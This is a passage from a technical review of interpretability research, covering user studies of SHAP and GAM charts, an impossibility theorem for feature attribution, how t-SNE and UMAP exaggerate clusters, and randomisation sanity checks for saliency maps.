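Everyone in the experiment worked with charts, so it cannot show whether the charts helped or hindered. It does show that data scientists can look at a faithful chart of an obvious fault, feel confident that they understand it, and move on.

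### A survey with scrambled charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed a larger group of people with machine learning experience and got 197 usable responses. Each person saw charts from either the GAM or SHAP. For about half of them, the researchers had scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top and the most important at the bottom.

With both normal and scrambled charts, participants with the GAM read the charts more accurately than those with SHAP, were more confident that they understood them, and reported less mental effort. This is good evidence that the GAM charts were easier to read. But the two groups also had different models, because calculating SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long, so the study compared combinations of model and charts, not charts alone.

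Scrambling did not affect how accurately people read the charts. The reading questions asked, for example, which feature was third most important according to the chart, and people can read that from a false chart as easily as from a true one. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the model.

People with scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable than people with normal charts, and the GAM users in this group were more sceptical than the SHAP users. But the group was no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and its ratings of whether the model was ready for use did not differ significantly. Across the survey, only 18.3% of people gave a low rating for readiness and 14.2% were neutral.

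Some had just looked at the model's accuracy and relied on their experience with such numbers. This is a defensible way to judge a model, though it would make the charts irrelevant to the decision. Others used the charts to construct a story. One person with scrambled SHAP charts concluded that college education, full-time work, marriage and being white indicated a high income, and thought this made sense. The features were all plausible, so almost any order would have supported such a story.

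Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score axis on the charts of single predictions, and only 1.9% did so for the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or people's actual incomes. More experienced participants read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. This last result comes from an unplanned analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered comparisons.

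### Clearer charts and lower trust

A better design might help if people have trouble reading the charts. Collaris and colleagues compared three common ways of drawing SHAP values, using predicted house prices in Boston. A bar chart gives each feature a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended, so that the bars lead from the average price to the predicted one. A force plot puts all the features in a single strip, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other.

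The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, but most had no background in AI. In the first experiment, 267 people answered nine questions about each of two charts. The waterfall plot did no better than the bar chart, even on questions about how features add up, which it is meant to make clear. The force plot did worse, mainly among people who saw it first. A follow-up tested redesigned waterfall and force plots on 279 new people. The redesign brought no clear improvement, and the force plot's disadvantage was less certain. The researchers tentatively recommend plain bar charts.

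*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) also looked at trust. The researchers trained a model on the census data to recommend loans, and it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Each of 438 people, most of them not experts, saw seven of the model's decisions in one of six chart designs. In one case, a man and a woman with otherwise identical records got different answers. The researchers used the same feature order and contribution values in every design where they could, so the LIME row below reflects how LIME draws its charts, not how it calculates attributions.

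| Design | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bars | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (coloured table) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Ceteris-paribus profiles show how the output for one person would change if a single feature changed. People did poorly on the comprehension questions when shown these profiles, but two of the three questions were about which features mattered most and whether they raised or lowered the output. The scores therefore favour attribution bar charts, which display those answers directly, while readers have to infer them from a profile.

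Across all participants, better comprehension went with lower trust, which was the right response to this model. The correlation (−0.28) apparently arose because people who understood more also saw more bias, and people who saw bias trusted the model less. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no clear effect of its own on trust.

Follow-up experiments with 380 more people support this account. When Kaufman and colleagues added explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and trust fell by 0.26. When they replaced the biased model with one that approved men and women at similar rates, trust rose by 0.44. A clear chart can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on the model.

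A chart's design could also raise trust without justification. For the same biased model, a chart that showed extra plots on hover made people see less bias than a simplified chart did and trust the model 0.20 standard deviations more, with almost no difference in comprehension. Self-interest affected trust far more than any of this. People trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan.

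In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested how far irrelevant information can raise trust. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The 83 participants did not learn this, or that the model used only race and gender.

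One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a well-known university had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all this plus histograms of the candidate's grades and other features, and short profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. The supporting information was all correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked. The third group agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. It also followed more of the wrong predictions, 89.3% compared with 75.3%.

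Nobody in any group described the model's rule fully. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender, and people in the groups with more information did so less often. The groups were small and most differences in fairness ratings were not significant, so the result for agreement is more reliable. That result fits with the loan experiments. Extra detail about a biased model lowers trust if it exposes the bias, but can raise trust if it doesn't.

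Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to write explanations of seven visualisations, including SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots. The 128 participants rated each visualisation with and without the text. On five-point scales, the text raised their self-rated understanding of how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Participants who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

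Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood more. In the experiment with the jagged curves, self-ratings were barely related to how well people could predict the model, so a 0.35 gain in self-rated understanding could come from real learning or from reading a fluent text. The higher trust is just as hard to interpret. The language model had instructions to end by saying how the visualisation helps real users and to include accuracy improvements where it could. One text therefore said that heatmaps had made factory inspectors more accurate, which promotes the method but doesn't explain the prediction. The study had no placebo text, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the content.

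### What readers wrongly infer

A person can read every bar correctly and still draw a false conclusion from the chart. Collaris and colleagues asked participants how the predicted house price would change if a certain feature increased. SHAP values cannot show this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall in line with the feature's bar. Some may have ignored the chart and relied on common sense, for instance that more crime makes houses cheaper. That would also be a mistake, because the question was about the model's predictions, not actual house prices in Boston.

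Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom, most with little knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts disease risk. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation showed to be true or false and one that it did not. The possible answers included "cannot infer from the explanation".

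The feature-importance charts in this study, which were not SHAP charts, showed how much the whole model relied on each feature, but not whether a high value raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants assessed two statements, one of which could be checked against the chart, and 68% answered that one correctly. The other was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. Fewer than 39% recognised that the chart did not show whether this was true, and those who got it wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

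People generally read too much into the explanations that were easy to understand. They scored highest (85%) on what was shown by a plot of how two features jointly affected one person's prediction, but many wrongly took those two features to be the most important in the model. Textual counterfactuals were harder to understand (53% correct), but people recognised their limits better than those of any other explanation (39% correct).

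Part of the problem may lie in the test. People expect a quiz question to have an answer, and participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight questions on average, although it was correct for four. This reluctance probably inflates the error rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the people who made the mistake were more confident. Managers also expect a chart to answer their questions, so the same reluctance may arise outside the test.

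### An impossibility theorem

Better training would not enable anyone to tell the effect of a change from a SHAP value, because the value does not contain that information. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their proof treats reading an attribution as a test between two hypotheses, for example that if the person worked slightly longer hours, the score would rise or that it would fall.

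The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model is the sum of simpler models, the model's attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method common for image networks, meet both conditions.

Another premise is that the models the user might be facing are flexible enough to behave one way close to this person's record and another way further from it, as neural networks easily are. Finally, the user has only the attributions for this one person and cannot query the model. From these premises, Bilodeau and colleagues derive that using the attributions can be no better than random guessing.

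A small example shows why. Let the reference group consist of equal numbers of people who work 20, 40 and 60 hours a week, and let two models use only hours:

| Weekly hours | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For someone who works 40 hours, both models give a score of 0.5, and both have an average score of 0.4. Because SHAP is complete, hours must get an attribution of +0.1 in both. But working more hours would raise this person's score in model A and lower it in model B. Anyone who sees only the +0.1 must give the same answer for both models, so they will be wrong about one. Tossing a coin does not help, because anything that raises the chance of being right about A lowers the chance of being right about B by the same amount.

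The same problem arises in models with many features because SHAP attributions are linear. Subtracting model A from model B leaves a function that is +0.5 at 20 hours, 0 at 40 and −0.5 at 60. Because its average is also zero, the version of SHAP that fills in absent features from other people's records gives every feature an attribution of zero at 40 hours. Adding this function to a larger model doesn't change any bar on this person's chart, although it may reverse the effect of longer hours. The full theorem uses the same method, with small changes around the person's record and compensating changes far away.

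A bar of zero can also mislead. If the scores were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the average would be 0.4. A person working 40 hours, who scores 0.4, would then get an attribution of zero for hours, even though the model depends only on hours. This matters for people who use attributions to check that a model ignores a feature it should not use. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that may rely on a watermark.

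The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not establish how often real models behave like model B. Where a score rises steadily with a feature, a guess from the sign of the bar will often be right for people well above or below the average, but the chart does not show whether the score rises steadily. The researchers also report that the problem arises in neural networks trained on real data, not only in artificial examples.

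SHAP still has several valid uses. Its values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their response to each feature is a straight line. In these models, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average, so a positive bar for someone who works longer hours than average means that more hours raise the score. When the program fills in absent features from other people's records, a nonzero attribution also proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, although a zero does not prove that the model ignores it.

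A simpler way to find out how changing a feature would affect the model's output is to change it and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such brute-force querying can outperform both SHAP and integrated gradients once the user has said exactly what they want to know. A ceteris-paribus profile is a chart of such queries, and the curve in a GAM is in effect one too, since it shows what every value of the feature would add to the score. The results still describe only the model. A higher score for someone with more schooling on record does not mean that going back to school would raise their income.

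The theorem also does not cover a plot of SHAP values for many people, which contains far more information than one person's bars. If the model is a sum of separate curves, plotting everyone's attribution for age against their age reproduces the age curve, shifted up or down. The SHAP users in the study by Kaur and colleagues had both the bars and a plot of this kind, which showed the spike at 38. Most of the 11 data scientists still raised no concern about the spike.

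## Two-dimensional maps of what a network has learned

A feature-importance chart describes a model by its named input features, but the activations that a neural network computes between input and output are long lists of unnamed numbers. In LLaMa, the language model that Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) studied in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, each list contains 4,096 numbers. Nobody can read such a list, but a program can treat it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space and measure its distance from other points. A two-dimensional map is meant to show which points are close together.

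The simplest method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the two-dimensional view of the points that keeps as much of their variation as possible, which is often very little. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) maps 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, after a language model had turned each one into a list of 768 numbers. The PCA map keeps 6.6% of the variation and looks like a blur. Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, produce maps with distinct clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

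Practitioners hope that such clusters reveal what a network has learned. *HOLE* (2025) proposes a tool for inspecting clusters of activations and takes well-separated clusters as a sign that the network has learned useful features. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses UMAP to map the second-last layer of a network that separates real astronomical detections from false ones. Researchers also map heatmaps this way to find groups of similar ones. Depending on how the program drew the map, one cluster of wolves and another of huskies may or may not support the conclusion that the network separates the two easily and that no picture falls in between.

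### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), a method from 2008, first turns distances in the original space into probabilities. For each point i, it calculates how likely i would be to pick each other point j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ the sum of exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²) over all other points k

Here d is the distance between two points, and σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The program then averages the two directions and divides by the number of points n, so that the probabilities of all pairs add up to 1:

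pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) ÷ 2n

The user controls σᵢ through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. If p(j|i) is equal for 30 points and zero for all others, point i has a perplexity of 30. In general, the perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). The program searches for the σᵢ that gives each point the chosen perplexity, so σᵢ is larger in sparse regions than in dense ones.

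Next, the program places the points on the plane and calculates probabilities there with a different formula, in which D is the distance on the map:

qᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + D(i,j)²) ÷ the sum of 1/(1 + D(k,l)²) over all pairs k, l

This function has a heavy tail, so it falls much more slowly at long distances than the exponential does. A plane has far less room around each point than a space with hundreds of dimensions, so moderately distant points would otherwise crowd together on the map. The heavy tail lets them move further apart.

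Finally, the program moves the points in small steps to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Each term has the weight pᵢⱼ, so the penalty is high when close neighbours end up far apart on the map and much lower when two unrelated points end up side by side.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) first links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and weights each link. It then pulls linked points together on the plane, while a general repulsion pushes points apart. t-SNE also balances attraction and repulsion, but UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are more compact, as de Bodt and colleagues explain.

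### What can be read from the map

In a made-up example with four inputs, the activations of A and B are 1 unit apart, as are those of C and D, and every other pair is 3 units apart. At a perplexity of about 1.9, A's neighbour probabilities are 0.8 for B and 0.1 each for C and D. The best map puts A and B on one spot and C and D on another, 2.65 units away. It matches the original probabilities exactly, because 1/(1 + 0) is eight times 1/(1 + 2.65²), just as 0.8 is eight times 0.1.

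The map correctly shows that A's nearest neighbour is B. The objective supports this kind of reading, although errors are unavoidable in larger datasets. The size of a cluster means little, since the distance within each pair has shrunk from 1 unit to zero. More generally, σᵢ adapts to each region, which removes much of the difference between dense and sparse clusters.

The distance between clusters is no more reliable. Lowering the perplexity from 1.9 to 1.5 moves the two spots from 2.65 to 4.0 units apart, although the data are the same. The wrong perplexity can also break clusters up. When van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, used t-SNE on three well-separated clusters of 50 points, each cluster split into many small ones at a perplexity of 2.

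A map can show a gap between two clusters even when intermediate cases exist. De Bodt and colleagues got separate clusters when they mapped the genotypes of 3,450 people from 26 populations with t-SNE and UMAP. They warn that a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between the two. On a map of activations, a picture whose activations lie between those of two classes could likewise appear inside the wolf cluster.

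### A proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters

Earlier researchers had proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked whether the reverse holds, so that a clear cluster on the map means a clear cluster in the data. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for each point is

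s = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

where a is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all points, S, is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that barely differ.

The theorem assumes a dataset X of n points, divided into at least two clusters with more than one point each, whose silhouette score is well defined. For every ε above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset X_ε such that

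S(X_ε) = ε · S(X), yet t-SNE(X_ε) = t-SNE(X) at every perplexity.

Here t-SNE(X) means all the maps at which the program could stop because small movements of the points don't change the divergence to first order. The same map can therefore come from strongly or very weakly separated clusters. For two clusters of equal size, Bergam and colleagues also prove that a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

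The proof relies on the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the result of the first formula. It multiplies the top and every term of the bottom by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels out. In the example with four inputs, adding 99 to each squared distance puts A 10 units from B and 10.4 units from C and D. The silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04, but the best map still consists of two perfectly tight spots. Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the map either, so shrinking the distances and then adding a constant can bring the score as close to zero as one likes while the map stays the same.

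Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset for a real one of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were almost indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data were far less separate. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both, but in different positions.

The impostor keeps the order of all distances, so its clusters are real but weak. The exact construction needs n − 1 dimensions for n points (2,637 for the blood cells), so a layer with 768 units could not produce it for thousands of inputs. But something close to it arises naturally, because random noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the map hardly changed.

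They acknowledge that this can be an advantage, because t-SNE may find real clusters underneath the noise. But the viewer still cannot tell a major division in the data from a slight one. In the extreme case of 200 points that were all equally far apart, changing the squared distances by about 1% produced strikingly different maps.

A map without clusters does not prove that the data has none. Adding one point at the overall average of 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions made both clusters disappear from the t-SNE map, because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point. Both methods also hide outliers. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE gives even the most remote point some neighbours, so it has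 to place that point near others.

### How researchers use the maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and recorded how researchers interpreted their maps. A paper could contain several kinds of interpretation.

| What the authors read from the map | Papers (of 71) |
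|---|---|
| Comparison of several clusters | 46 |
| Meaning of regions, directions or axes | 34 |
| Relation to another variable, such as one shown by colour | 29 |
| Description of a single cluster | 23 |
| Description of a single point | 9 |
| Comparison of several points | 8 |
| Outliers | 5 |

The two most common readings are the ones that t-SNE and UMAP support least. But most of the 71 papers used PCA, in which directions and long distances are meaningful, so the 46 papers were not necessarily wrong. Cashman and colleagues call misuse common but do not count the papers that made each error. Their examples include comparing distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them, and treating the four quarters of a map as four groups. Some authors ran statistical tests on the map's coordinates instead of the original data.

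Researchers most often used the map to test whether their measurements could distinguish known categories. They coloured the points by category and took visible separation as confirmation. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the original data instead, because a classifier can use the information that the map discards. They also found that papers failed to report settings such as perplexity, so readers cannot rule out that the researchers picked the setting that produced the most convincing picture.

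*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 visual analytics papers. It reports that practitioners in this field also often use these maps to study relationships between clusters, though one might expect them to have more expertise.

### Repeating the map

t-SNE and UMAP involve chance, so running the program again is an obvious precaution. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes an experiment with 31 datasets in which UMAP mapped each one up to 1,000 times with the same settings. Stability varied widely. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts could honestly give different answers to the question of how many there were.

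Stable maps could also mislead. One dataset was sampled from a three-dimensional bell curve, which has a single dense centre and no clusters. The median of 1,000 maps was almost identical to a single map, yet it showed meaningless dense and sparse patches. Repeating the mapping could not reveal that the patches were meaningless, because every run used the same sample, with the same accidental gaps between points.

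The paper therefore recommends changing the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and then taking each point's median position across the runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches with little effect on the usual quality scores. The paper also proposes five ways to draw the variation between runs, such as an ellipse around each point, but leaves testing which of them help analysts to future work.

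Ning and colleagues found that in the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa, the outputs of the attention components, which pass information between words, occupied different regions of the UMAP map from the outputs of the other main components, called MLPs. They repeated the mapping to check this, and the separation appeared in every run, although in some LLaMa runs a few outliers squeezed nearly everything else into a small area.

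Their PCA plots are stronger evidence. PCA projects points onto a flat plane, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them, so a gap in the plot must also exist in the original space. However, each point in these plots was an average over many texts, so the gap applies to typical outputs and not necessarily to every output.

### Checking a cluster in the original space

Defenders of the maps treat them as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. De Bodt and colleagues, 21 specialists including one of UMAP's inventors, compare them to microscopes. A map can reveal something unexpected, such as duplicated samples, wrong labels or a cluster of retracted papers, and researchers should then test what they think they see. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise warns against accepting insights from UMAP without experimental validation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP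 in this way, to explore the internal features of language models that detect suicidal thoughts but not to define groups among those features.

van der Hoorn and colleagues developed a check that needs no map. It uses the weighted links between neighbours that t-SNE or UMAP calculates in the original space, together with a label for each point. For activations, the label could be the class of the input. The check calculates two scores:

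- Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Low precision means that the groups are mixed in the original space.
- Recall, in its more lenient version, is high when chains of links connect a point to all others with the same label. Low recall means that the group may fall apart on the map.

In the example with three clusters of 50 points, both scores were perfect at a perplexity of 5. Precision fell to 0.92 at a perplexity of 80 and to 0.37 at 149, so one can tell before drawing a map that those settings are too high.

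The researchers also applied the check to 19,029 brain nerve fibres in eight classes. On one UMAP map, one class appeared to cut another in two. But recall for the divided class was very high, so its members were connected in the original space and the split was an artefact. A second run with the same settings showed the class in one piece. Silhouette scores calculated on the two maps were better for the second, but could not have shown that the split in the first was false.

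The check cannot show how far apart two clusters are, because it uses the same neighbour weights as the map. In the example with four inputs, the original data and the impostor would get identical scores. Telling them apart requires a silhouette score calculated from the original activations, which is 0.67 for one and 0.04 for the other. Even a high score describes only how the network arranges its inputs. To find out whether the model uses the difference between two clusters, one has to change the activations and observe the output.

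## Saliency maps from networks with random weights

Some popular saliency methods produce almost the same map for a network with random weights as for a trained one, because of how they calculate the maps. Their maps can therefore trace the bird in a photograph even when the network has not learned to recognise birds. Viewers may still think the network has recognised the bird, because a saliency map is laid over the image it explains and they tend to judge it by whether it covers the right object.

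### Four ways to calculate a map

Let S(x) be the network's score for one class, where x is the list of pixel values. The gradient map gives each pixel i the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. In a linear model, the derivative is the pixel's weight.

The program finds the derivatives by backpropagation, starting from the score and working back one layer at a time. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which let positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). On the way back, the signal passes only through units that were active for this image. Guided backpropagation, which comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also blocks every negative signal:

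gradient: new signal = 1[z > 0] · R

guided backpropagation: new signal = 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] · R

Here R is the signal arriving from the layer above, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method became popular because its pictures are cleaner. But Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that it produces nearly identical maps for different classes, such as "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals.

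Their own method, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer. Each filter in such a layer slides over the image and produces a grid of activations, Aᵏ. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each grid, and then adds up the grids with these averages as weights:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The final ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so the map was blurry when enlarged to the size of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

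Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline x′, usually a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline to the image and average the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x′ = 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between the two outputs.

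Both numbers are correct. A small change at x = 2 has no effect on the output, and reducing x to zero lowers the output by 1. A simpler method, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient at x by x and also gives 0 here.

### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can help someone debug a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. They tested this as follows:

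1. Calculate the map of a trained network for one image.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one closest to the output, with random numbers and calculate the map again.
3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well and repeat, until no learned weights remain.

They also randomised a single layer while leaving the others intact. Their largest network, which they randomised in 17 stages, was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. The smaller networks recognised items of clothing or handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

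One measure of similarity was the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The team calculated it for both the signed attributions and their absolute values. Another measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and a third compares the directions of the edges in them.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. Their signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several more stages, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high.

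In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of a properly trained network. Guided backpropagation still gave most of a digit positive attributions, and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape, although many signs had changed. An analyst who saw only these pictures could have taken them for maps of a working network.

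### Why an untrained network can outline the object

An edge detector is a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained model, but Adebayo and colleagues show that its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those of guided backpropagation. They also show mathematically that a network with a single convolutional filter can act as an edge detector even if the filter is random.

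In a made-up version with one row of pixels, the filter has the weights 1, 1 and −1.5. The pixels have a brightness of 1 on the left and 5 on the right. The network passes the filter's outputs through ReLU units and adds them up. Where the brightness is constant, the filter's output is positive (0.5 on the left, 2.5 on the right), so every unit is active and every pixel has a gradient of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. At the two pixels beside the boundary, the filter's output is negative, so the ReLU units switch off. The four pixels nearest the boundary therefore have gradients of −0.5, −1.5, 1 and 2. The saliency map is uniform except around the boundary, even though the filter is untrained.

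Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same thing happens in networks with many layers. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) gives a more specific theory for guided backpropagation. It concludes that the method partly reconstructs the input image, regardless of the network's decision.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input retain the object because they multiply the gradients by the pixel values, or by their difference from the baseline. The black background of a digit therefore gets an attribution of exactly zero in any network, and the digit stands out even if the gradients are random.

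### Replies about signs and tasks

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients against an earlier version of the experiment, which had compared only absolute values. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and both maps are zero there, so their rank correlation must be high whatever the networks do. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they took absolute values but left out the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying an image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gave almost the same figure, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image.

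This is a good defence of the numbers that integrated gradients produces, but a weaker defence of the heatmaps made from them. People looking at a heatmap see the shape first, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that researchers need to find out how viewers interpret such maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it. A trained network's map should also highlight the digit, because it determines the answer. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method is not at fault. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, whose photographs often show one centred object.

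Their remedy is to consider every task t for which an image x could serve as an example:

effect of the model = Σₜ [map(x; Mₜ) − map(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Mₜ is a network trained for task t, M′ is a random one, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original test used only the ordinary task, so Yona and Greenfeld designed others in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture:

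- Half of the digits had lost their bottom half, and the network had to tell these from the complete ones.
- A digit appeared with a rectangle, a circle or no added shape. One network had to name the digit and another the shape.
- Two small photographs appeared together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

Guided backpropagation passed these tasks. Its maps highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other, and both differed visibly from a random network's map. In the third task, it highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon.

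These examples refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The reader has to compare the maps by eye, but the differences are large and the correct answers are known. But the original problem remains for someone debugging an ordinary classifier. If the map of a photograph would look the same whether or not the network had learned anything, then even a correct map gives no evidence about what the network learned.

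### Flaws in the measurement

Guided backpropagation also does well on a version of the deletion score. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies, one by one, and recorded how far the network's score fell. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it did worse than all three in the randomisation test.

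Binder and colleagues trace part of the conflict to SSIM. For each pair of patches A and B, this measure multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so they get close to the lowest possible similarity, which the test counts as the best result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. Gradient maps may therefore score well partly because they are noisy, and rank correlation has the same weakness.

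Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights has ten strong inputs and ten weak ones, and the strong inputs are ten times larger. When the weighted sum of the strong inputs is positive, the weighted sum of the weak inputs exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

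Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original scores. A saliency map that hardly changed therefore accurately reflected how little the network had changed.

They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot be used to rank the methods that pass. They acknowledge that their own blurring test is also imperfect. The network never saw partly blurred pictures in training, and hiding regions in another way may produce a different ranking.

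### Revised tests

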